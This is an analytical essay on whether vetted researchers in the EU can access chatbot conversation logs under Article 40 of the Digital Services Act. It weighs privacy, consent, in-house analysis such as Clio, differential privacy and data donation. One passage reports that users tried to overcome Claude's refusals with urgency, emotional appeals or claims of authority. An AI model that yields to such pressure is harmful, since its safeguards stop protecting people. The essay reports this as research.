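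Article 40 also takes the choice of researchers away from the company, so a critical researcher doesn't need a contact at OpenAI to get an answer. Researchers accept a duty to publish when they apply, though supporters often call it a right. The company can object to a request on two grounds, neither of which concerns what the study might conclude. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine under the DSA, while ending a voluntary partnership risks bad publicity at most.

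Even supporters expect these advantages to be hard to secure in practice. Pierri and colleagues warn of delays, technical hurdles and legal obstruction from platforms whose legal departments are far larger than any university's. They also say that researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to get through the application for data. A cooperative company could voluntarily share more data, and sooner, than a reluctant one would after a long dispute, so whether the legal duty gives researchers more than voluntary sharing depends on how quickly coordinators decide and whether the Commission enforces their decisions.

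### Whether researchers can be trusted with the logs

A researcher could leak the conversations, try to identify who wrote them, or use them for another purpose. Supporters reply that strangers already read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, a woman in the story, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. King also told Congress that developers face little or no oversight of how they handle users' data. Vetted access would add a few readers whose funding, security plans and purpose a public authority had examined.

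Academics who hold records of sensitive conversations have set similar conditions for sharing them with other academics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Other academics will be able to apply for a defined part of the data for a stated purpose, under an agreement that bans re-identification, redistribution and commercial use. In medicine, the UK Biobank is a much larger precedent. It gives approved researchers around the world access to health data on half a million people.

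Unlike the people whose data is shared under Article 40, the people in both precedents agreed to take part in research. *How People Use ChatGPT* also warns that people describe their workplaces, relatives and life events, and that no automatic method reliably removes such details. Even an honest researcher could recognise a neighbour or have the data stolen.

The Center for Humane Technology accepts that the privacy concerns are significant but thinks leaving the data solely with the companies is riskier. It doesn't try to measure either risk. Its judgement would be right if secure processing environments kept the conversations from leaking and researchers found serious harms in them that the companies had missed or not disclosed.

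## The case against letting outsiders read chat logs

Opponents of access object most to the lack of consent. If the Ghent team received its 20,000 conversations about self-harm, nobody would have asked the people who wrote them for permission. People tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly. Vetting researchers doesn't solve the consent problem, though it can reduce the privacy risk that comes with each additional reader.

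OpenAI has publicly made a large part of this argument, though in resisting a newspaper's lawyers rather than researchers. Privacy scholars and campaigners have made other parts of it, mostly when discussing what companies and governments may do with chats.

### What users think of sharing

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, about as sensitive as browsing history, and less sensitive than texts and phone calls.

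The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read 30 short scenarios where someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Respondents gave each scenario two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how appropriate the sharing was and one for how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information.

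The recipients included university researchers in computer science and social science, and one of the purposes was "studying the risks of AI to society". Only the procedural details made a detectable difference. Respondents scored a university researcher about the same as an insurance company, and research on AI risks about the same as personalised advertising.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
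|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| University computer scientist instead of a hospital | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |
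| Studying AI risks instead of improving the user's experience | +0.4 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |

These effects are small, and the average score for appropriateness was only 38. Adding up the estimates for the most careful version, in which a computer scientist studies AI risks with the user's consent and all identifying details removed, gives about 43, still below the midpoint of the scale. If nobody tells the user, which is closer to vetted access, the figure falls to about 39.

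The survey gives researchers little reason to presume goodwill, but its finding about recipients is hard to accept as it stands, because it would mean that people don't care whether a hospital or an insurer gets their conversations. Respondents who read 30 nearly identical paragraphs may have settled on one general answer, and Tran and colleagues think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones. No scenario mentioned a public authority that vets researchers or a system that stops them copying the data, so the survey can't show whether those conditions would reassure anyone. Telling users did about as well as asking them, which may help supporters of access.

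### Strangers already read the chats

Supporters reply that strangers already read the chats, and this applies to more than the companies' own staff. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that the companies may also share chats with cloud hosts, analytics services, customer-support systems and outside reviewers. The companies rarely explain in their policies which of these recipients can read the text. On ChatGPT and Grok, users who have opted out of training can undo that choice for a whole conversation by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI has also begun testing ads in the United States that can draw on past chats.

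The reply refutes the claim that access would end a confidential relationship, but it doesn't show that users have accepted outside researchers. Tran and colleagues designed their survey using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person disclosed it. A patient may expect a nurse to read their file without agreeing to let a sociologist read it. The GDPR also requires a provider's contractors to follow its instructions, whereas vetted researchers are meant to pursue their own questions.

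An opponent can also answer that if too many people can already read these conversations, the remedy may be to let fewer people read them. Christakis has proposed a way to do that.

### Sealed Mode and what it would leave to study

Christakis wants providers to offer a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing. Current protections are "promise-based", because users have to trust that a company will follow its own policy. Sealed Mode would replace some of that trust with technical and organisational limits on what the company can do.

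The company would delete sealed chats quickly and would not train its models on them, use them for advertising or pick them at random for quality checks. If the user agreed to a health profile so that the chatbot could remember their medication, the profile would stay separate from the rest of the product. Staff could open a conversation only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and the system would log each access so that independent reviewers could check it.

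Christakis doesn't prescribe a particular technology. At a minimum, the company would encrypt sealed chats, store them separately and tightly restrict access. A stricter version would process them inside hardware the company can't see inside. Apple has offered a similar system for its AI features since 2024. Christakis reports in the second part of the study, from June 2026, that Meta had just launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI.

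Under the minimum version, researchers could in principle still get some text. But if the company deleted sealed chats after three days, it could give the Ghent team a three-month sample only by keeping copies, which would defeat the purpose of the mode. Chats that the system had flagged as dangerous and passed to staff might be kept longer, but they would not help researchers find the dangerous chats it had missed.

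Under the stricter version, a company could truthfully tell the coordinator that it had no access to the data, which is one of the two grounds on which it can object under Article 40(5). Researchers would be left with test prompts, conversations donated by users, and any totals the system had counted before it discarded the text, such as the number of referrals to a crisis line. Nobody could go back later to look for a kind of harm that the engineers had not thought to count.

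Ordinary chats would remain available, but many of the conversations about health and self-harm would have moved to Sealed Mode. If harmful replies about self-harm then became rarer in the ordinary logs, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had improved or the people most at risk had switched modes.

Christakis accepts that providers can't step in to prevent harm in conversations they can't see. The loss to research is just as serious, because a sealed chatbot could give dangerous medical advice for months without its maker or anyone else knowing how often. Sealed Mode is the most complete answer to the privacy objection, but it would be easier to defend if its designers also planned from the start how outsiders could check its safety.

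### Whether readers would drive users away

Loss of privacy could also harm people whose conversations never leak. Christakis argues that users who are unsure who can read their chats may leave out important details or avoid the subjects where a chatbot could help them most. EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues in a piece about police access that a lack of privacy protections would deter people from using AI for "learning, expression, and seeking help".

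Some people who confide in chatbots may have nowhere else to turn. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) list stigma around formal help, a shortage of therapists and poor insurance among the reasons people bring emotional problems to chatbots. A survey of 1,009 American teenagers and young adults, described in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), suggests that many seek such advice without their parents or a clinician knowing. A teenager who hides a problem from their family might well stop writing about it if they expected a stranger to read it.

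The closest evidence comes from interviews with 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health, reported in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other third parties might get their chats, and ten withheld or disguised details or took technical precautions. Seven wrongly believed that US health-privacy law protected what they wrote.

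Fear that others would read their chats mostly changed how these people wrote. One woman, aged 65 to 74, thought researchers already had access to ChatGPT conversations, so she asked the chatbot to treat her as a character in a book and kept using it. Those who took precautions said doing so made them feel much freer to talk about their feelings. Eleven people took no precautions, and five of them said they hoped their data would help others.

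The interviews can't show how many people avoid chatbots, because everyone interviewed was still using one. They also didn't test how people would react to vetted research. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health advice and 27% had used it for mental health support. Most users would probably never hear of a careful study under Article 40, but news of a leak from one could deter people who had no connection with the research.

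### Theft and legal demands

OpenAI set out its objections to outside readers most fully in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The newspaper and other publishers demanded a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI called its users' data "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". It also warned that letting outside lawyers and consultants handle chats is a security risk, according to CyberInsider's *OpenAI fights NYT demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations*.

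In a court filing that November, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order to produce the chats invaded the privacy of millions of people who had no part in the case. It added that the publishers themselves had admitted that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. According to Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections*, OpenAI said it had offered less intrusive options, such as targeted searches.

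Research on rare harms faces a similar objection, since about 19,900 of the Ghent team's 20,000 conversations might contain no harmful reply. But those conversations are still relevant, because the team needs them to calculate the rate of harmful replies.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's argument, finding that "exhaustive de-identification" and other safeguards would protect users, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT’s Demand for 20 Million ChatGPT Conversations*. OpenAI appealed, lost and complied, according to its own running account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag said that people should not over-dramatise the demand, because the publishers wanted to analyse the chats, not publish them. Vetted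 researchers would also analyse the chats rather than publish them, and they have no lawsuit to win. But the ruling does not show that de-identification works on text this personal, and it binds no authority in the EU.

Once one party has obtained chat logs, others may seek them too. According to Christakis, the publishers' demand grew to more than 100 million de-identified conversations within three months of the order. OpenAI has a standing procedure for lawyers who want user data in civil cases. A university that held 20,000 conversations about self-harm could also receive legal demands for them, and its copy would be another target for theft.

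Chat logs have already leaked. Tran and colleagues cite the chatbot provider WotNot, which exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in 2024. They also mention ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations that researchers used until it was withdrawn after social security numbers were found in it. Because ShareGPT was public, it is weak evidence about controlled access, but it shows that chats can reach researchers with such details still in them.

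Supporters can answer that researchers do not need their own copy of the conversations if they work in a secure environment on the provider's servers. This removes the second copy as a target, but not every added risk. A twelve-month study may require the provider to keep conversations that users have since deleted, and those conversations would remain open to theft and legal demands for longer.

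### Trade secrets

Article 40(5) already lets a provider object if a request would expose trade secrets, such as how its filters work. A large sample of prompts and replies could help a competitor train a model, but the rules on independence and permitted use are meant to keep the data away from competitors. Anyone can also collect a chatbot's replies by using it. Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason to refuse all access to the conversations.

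Letting outsiders read chat logs could expose users' own secrets. Christakis notes that people discuss professional secrets and legal strategies with consumer chatbots. An engineer might paste an employer's unreleased design into a personal account, and removing names and addresses would not hide it. The employer would probably never learn that a researcher had seen the design. Researchers must keep such material confidential. The risk is greater for a study that samples all chats at random than for one limited to conversations about self-harm, few of which would contain such secrets.

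## The case for studying chat logs without handing them over

Researchers can study chatbot conversations in two ways that don't require a company to send them any, although supporters and opponents of vetted access both tend to picture researchers reading conversations supplied by the company. In an in-house analysis, the Ghent team would send OpenAI questions about conversations flagged for self-harm, and the company would answer them from its own logs, returning only descriptions and counts. In a data donation, the team would recruit ChatGPT users willing to export and share their own conversations. With either method, outsiders could read a conversation only if the user who had it agreed.

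### How in-house analysis works

The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents the system as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations with Claude without anyone reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes its stages in more detail. Suppose a nurse in Leuven tells Claude about her divorce and asks whether she can take her new sleeping tablets after drinking wine.

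1. A small language model processes the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, or "facets". Asked what the user wants, it might write "advice on combining sleep medication with alcohol". Its instructions tell it to omit identifying details, so the nurse's town and job should disappear at this stage.
2. A second model converts that sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
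3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, and the nurse's question joins others about medicines. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model receives a sample of the sentences from each remaining group, plus some from other groups for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy, from 1 if it contains direct identifiers such as names to 5 if it contains only general details. A grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

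Clio can also arrange the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. For multiple-choice or numerical facets, it skips the grouping and counts the answers.

Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Anthropic also applies its minimum to combinations of two categories, which can hide figures on rare harms. If the Ghent team's 20,000 conversations contained 100 harmful replies, a minimum of 50 would let the team learn the total. But if four model versions had each produced 25 of those replies, the system would suppress all four figures. OpenAI could solve this by processing 200,000 conversations, which would give about 250 harmful replies per version without outsiders reading any of the conversations.

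### What three research groups did with Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot of this approach with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company believes the three groups were the first outsiders to run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

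The three groups wrote the research questions. Anthropic staff helped put the questions into a form the system could run, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Each group first tried its questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied Claude Code, the company's programming tool, using data from people who had let Anthropic train on it. The samples excluded business customers.

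According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the conversations never left the company's servers. Anthropic's staff first checked every cluster of similar conversations by hand and redacted or removed some. The research groups then received descriptions of the clusters, along with counts, and Anthropic has since published both.

| Group | Subject | Results | Share of conversations in redacted or removed clusters |
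|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | People led the work in 72% of conversations; about half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Early results: users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | Early results: newer models saved users more time | 2.96% |

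Oxford and METR were still writing up their studies when Anthropic reported on the pilot in August. METR had already prototyped its method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the estimated speedups from using AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. For the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two correlated.

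In the Stanford group's full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 17 facets to analyse 249,834 conversations. Of the tasks they could assess, 56% were at least "consequential", which usually meant the task affected other people or would be hard to undo. About a third of the conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations was closer to 37%, although Anthropic summarised the result as "over half of Claude conversations".

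None of the groups set out to study harmful replies, but some of the Stanford results come close to that subject. Some users tried to overcome Claude's refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority, and the system grouped these attempts together without a predefined category. A safety researcher would want to find patterns like this.

Safety researchers would also want to know what Anthropic held back. The company says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe the missing material more broadly, as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. The withheld clusters could be among the most relevant to a study of dangerous replies.

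### Labels that outsiders cannot check

The Stanford group couldn't compare Claude's labels with the conversations behind them. To test each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a Claude model's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the instructions until it got all ten right. The test is weak because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations they used to check them. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about one in four.

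WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. It removed one of Oxford's facets because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the answers. Anthropic's staff can refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

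When harm is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the results. Suppose a model caught all 100 harmful replies in the Ghent team's sample but also wrongly marked 1% of the 19,900 harmless conversations as harmful. OpenAI would report 299 harmful replies, about three times the true number, and the team would have no text to check for the mistake.

Claude also tends to find a problem when someone asks it to look for one. In its guidance for researchers, Anthropic warns that a cluster description can label simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It strongly recommends against treating clusters as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs. To measure how common something is, researchers should use multiple-choice questions with an option such as "nothing notable". That would reduce false alarms, but researchers would still need to know how many remained.

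In-house analysis is therefore better at showing what kinds of harm occur than at measuring how often they occur. It could also help researchers compare a chatbot's replies before and after a safety change, if the labelling errors stayed about the same. A new model that wrote in a different style could change those errors and make the comparison unreliable.

### Differential privacy and the proposals of 2024

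A minimum group size protects the nurse only if the other conversations in her group come from unrelated people. Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with WildChat data. They planted conversations of their own and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its live service, partly because an outsider would not know when Anthropic was sampling conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers Anthropic lets in, or people those researchers know, might have that information.

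Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Imagine that the company counts conversations about sleeping tablets twice, once with the nurse's data and once without. Under differential privacy, the two counts must be almost equally likely to produce any given published figure, so the figure reveals very little about whether she was included. For every possible result, the rule is:

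P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A lower value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the nurse's data as without it.

To meet this rule, the system caps how much each person can add to a count and adds a random number to the total. If each user could add only one conversation and ε were 1, a standard method would keep the published count within three of the true one about 95% of the time. A true count of 100 would usually appear as a number between 97 and 103, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but a true count of four could easily appear as one or seven. Each further question about the same people weakens the protection, so a team that wants hundreds of figures must accept more noise or a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy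 also doesn't correct errors in how the conversations were labelled.

In August 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) wrote that AI companies offered researchers no information about how people used their products. It proposed using differential privacy to give researchers direct access to chat logs. It also suggested data clean rooms, which resemble the secure processing environments in the EU's delegated act, and having companies run queries on researchers' behalf. CDT was not convinced that technical measures could reduce the privacy risks enough to justify direct access, so it asked lawmakers to let companies test such measures without legal repercussions.

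Anthropic's pilot has since put company-run queries into practice, though without differential privacy. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private system for summarising conversations. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a similar system that groups conversations and extracts keywords under differential privacy before a language model writes the summaries.

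Google has also combined differential privacy with hardware that prevents even the system's operator from seeing the data. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which a language model answers a developer's questions about how people use an AI tool, such as whether a user is frustrated. Outsiders can inspect which processing the system allows. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical design. According to slides published in June 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, an analyst can write any prompt but gets only capped and noised counts, with an epsilon of 1 per user for discovering new categories. Google designed the system for developers studying their own tools, but a company could use the same technology to answer outside researchers' questions.

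### How data donation works

Researchers can read the conversations that users donate. CSMaP, the New York University research centre, urged AI companies to make donation easier, because more people donate when it takes fewer steps. Its alternative was a browser plug-in that copied chats from the screen, but plug-ins are expensive to build, miss most phone use and can expose researchers to legal threats.

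ChatGPT users can now download their complete history and upload it to a research site. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access. The researchers explained the risks, asked for explicit consent and then surveyed the participants. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) already uses donated histories to study the safety of the chatbot's replies, drawing on the same panel of donors as *How People Use ChatGPT*.

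Some projects remove identifying details before the data leave the donor's computer. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a script in the donor's browser deleted names, email addresses and the account profile. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) let Character.AI users review and redact their logs before uploading them.

Protecting donors' identities can make it harder for them to withdraw their data. In the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers gave students the right to withdraw at any time but told them that a chat history could not be deleted once donated, because the researchers kept no record of whose it was. Consent forms can also be vague. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recontacted people who had donated ChatGPT histories and linked those histories to the donors' records on Prolific, a site that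 recruits people for paid studies. The new consent form mentioned "prior research records" but did not specifically name the ChatGPT histories.

Studies usually pay donors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* paid in line with the local minimum wage, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) paid more than the minimum. In the second study, 212 people in India also donated their Google Search and YouTube histories and answered a detailed survey. Vetted researchers could not easily build such a dataset because they apply for one service at a time.

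Donation can also produce large samples. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, who chose to share them for payment through the data company Measure Protocol. The histories contained more than 1.1 million prompts. The researchers received them without direct identifiers, restricted access to authorised team members and reported only aggregate results.

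Wang and colleagues looked for signs that people were struggling with answers about health or money, such as repeating a request or asking for clarification. To find the relevant conversations, they trained a classifier on 4,000 conversations that two team members had labelled by hand. The Stanford group could not have done this with Claude's logs. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests, but the link weakened as answers grew longer. Only 1,185 of the roughly 41,500 health conversations came from Gemini, so the study provides much less evidence about Gemini than about ChatGPT.

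### Who donates and who is missing

Most people who could donate their chat logs don't. In the study that linked ChatGPT histories to Prolific records, 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the original donation project (27%) completed it and donated. Those who do donate can differ from other users in ways that matter for safety. *The Rise of AI Companions* compared 237 donors with participants who kept their logs private. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the chatbot for longer or disclosed more to it, and less likely if they used it more intensely or had higher well-being.

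The researchers adjusted their results using estimates of how likely each participant was to donate their logs. The adjustment depends on assumptions about why people withhold logs, and nobody can fully test those assumptions without seeing the missing logs.

Studies that recruit through sites such as Prolific and Clickworker include almost no children, because those sites accept only adults. A reader commenting on the Center for Humane Technology's proposal raised this gap and suggested working with schools and universities. Parents would usually have to consent too, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot to keep something from their parents might refuse to take part.

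People in acute crisis are also unlikely to join a paid study and export their chats. Some donate later, as users did for the study of delusional conversations, but people who have died cannot. Eligibility rules can exclude others. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it would have missed someone who had a few disastrous conversations and then stopped. Donors may also have deleted their worst conversations before exporting.

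People whom users write about have no say in the donation. CSMaP argued that chatbot data avoid a privacy problem of social media data, because a chatbot history contains no posts by other people and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their prompts and the replies. But if the nurse in Leuven donated her conversation, her husband would be in it too. Her agreement with OpenAI does not protect his privacy, and a script that removed his name could leave the details of the divorce. *How People Use ChatGPT* acknowledges this problem and rules out publishing the conversations, even without names. In-house analysis protects the husband better, because outsiders receive only counts and general descriptions.

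### Who controls the sample, the tools and the permission

The main objection to in-house analysis is that the company controls the study. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, used its own model to label the conversations, paid for the runs and decided which results to release. It can also decline to run another study. Researchers depend less on the company when users donate their chat logs, but donated samples leave out some of the people safety researchers most need to study.

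Part of this objection applies to vetted access too. OpenAI would also select the Ghent team's 20,000 conversations, and the team could not easily tell if some were missing. Contracts can reduce the company's influence over what researchers say. Anthropic could review the three groups' work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. It could not stop them publishing inconvenient findings. Hardware like Google's could let outsiders check how a company had processed its logs, though not whether it had included all of them. Donated chat histories could give a rough independent check. If harmful replies were much more common among donors than in the company's figures, researchers would have reason to investigate, even though the difference might come from who had donated.

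A company can still refuse permission unless the law requires it to cooperate. A coordinator might use the delegated act's provision for "other access modalities" to order an in-house analysis for a team the company did not choose. This could be expensive, since Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive with only three groups.

The coordinator could also let the team read a small part of the data in a secure processing environment. If OpenAI's model marked 299 of the 20,000 conversations as harmful, the Ghent team could read those and discard the 199 false alarms. The team would also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful replies the model had missed. Outsiders would then see only the marked conversations and the sample, instead of all 20,000.

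## Which chatbots and conversations Article 40 reaches

A coordinator can order any of these arrangements only if Article 40 applies to the conversations, an assumption made so far in the Ghent example. Article 40 binds services that the Commission has designated. ChatGPT is the only chatbot designated in its own right, and the Commission's short explanation does not make clear whether most ChatGPT conversations are covered.

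### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the third very large online search engine, after Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, compared with Bing's 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The figure covers the six months to March 2026 and counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI had declared 120.4 million for the previous six months, according to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026). Companies calculate these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method.

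The European Commission explained in two sentences of a press release that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had still not published the decision itself two days later. Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers the classification defensible because the DSA lets a search engine return its results in any format and because many people use ChatGPT to search. OpenAI did not contest the classification, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

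The Commission lists OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company's main establishment in the EU, which confirms that Coimisiún na Meán is the coordinator. News reports differ on when the new duties begin. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, gives the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December. The Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", and the end of November would be only three months after notification.

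### Search, chat and "related systems"

Suppose a student whose conversation is in the Ghent sample asks ChatGPT where to find a counsellor. ChatGPT searches the web and links to a clinic. Later in the same conversation, the student writes that there is no point in going, and ChatGPT agrees without searching. On a narrow reading of the designation, researchers could ask for the exchange about the clinic but not the harmful one. On a broad reading, they could ask for both, as well as conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

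Article 40(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gives access for research on the risks described in Article 34(1), so the dispute depends on that provision. It covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of these related systems. In its press release, the Commission similarly announced that it would gain powers to investigate "any related system" of the newly designated services, though only "where applicable".

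The way ChatGPT works supports the broad reading. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to select a search mode because ChatGPT determines when a question calls for the live web. ChatGPT also bases its answers on the conversation so far, so what the student wrote earlier can affect both whether it searches and how it uses the results. A researcher who saw only the searched parts would have trouble explaining either.

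Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even without web access, because the model absorbed information from much of the internet during training and now retrieves it to answer questions. This stretches the DSA's definition too far, because a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", and a model answering from its training doesn't search any websites. Their reasoning would also make a language model on an offline laptop a search engine.

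The narrow reading starts from the fact that the Commission designated a search engine, based on a user count limited to search. Even some supporters of designation relied on separating search from ChatGPT's other functions. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition of a hosting service when its search function is "separated from its other features".

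The Commission has also divided services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that it designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging. In January 2026 it called WhatsApp a "hybrid service" too, and designated it because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. Private messaging "remains explicitly excluded from the scope of an online platform", according to the Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA* reports that, before deciding, the Commission had set out to separate Channels users from people who only sent messages.

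These precedents support the narrow reading less than they seem to. To be an online platform, a service must disseminate information to the public, and private messages don't meet that condition. The definition of a search engine has no such condition, and people's searches are private anyway. The Commission also included an express exclusion in its WhatsApp notice but not in its ChatGPT notice.

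Snapchat is also a complicated precedent. The Commission is investigating whether the company does enough to protect minors from users who contact them with harmful intent, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU regulators investigate Snapchat ‘for failing to protect children’*. Such contact can lead to private messages, so the Commission evidently considers some risks beyond the public part of a service. But it can examine Snapchat's age checks without reading private messages, and the investigation doesn't establish that researchers could request those messages.

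The broad reading is convincing for conversations in which ChatGPT searched at least once, because the search and the rest of the conversation affect each other. It is plausible but weaker for conversations with no search, where it rests almost entirely on the phrase "related systems". Nobody has yet tested that phrase in an application for chat logs, because OpenAI's duties have not begun.

The answer could determine whether the Ghent study is worth doing. Lorente and Gardhouse put the share of prompts that trigger a search at 46%, but for this they cite a Forbes column whose title is about company culture. The share may well be lower for messages about self-harm than for questions about trains or recipes. A sample limited to conversations with a search would also be a poor guide to those without one, because ChatGPT draws on outside sources only when it searches.

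The team could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to mark which replies used the web. If Coimisiún na Meán accepted only the narrow reading, the team could still use the marked replies. OpenAI might have to go to court to dispute the broad reading if the regulator accepted it.

### Whether a reply to one person is a systemic risk

The research must also concern a systemic risk. ChatGPT writes each reply for one person, whereas a single post that encourages self-harm can reach a million people. Mast notes that the EU designed the DSA for services that spread other people's content, so some of its rules fit chatbots imperfectly.

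A single harmful reply is hardly a systemic risk, but the same few models generate everyone's replies, so one flaw in a model's training could produce harmful replies for many people. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU received a reply encouraging self-harm in a given month, that would be about 1,600 people. Such a risk stems fairly literally from the "design or functioning" of the service. The Ghent team shouldn't have to prove in advance that such replies are common, because Article 40(4) allows research that contributes to the "detection" of risks.

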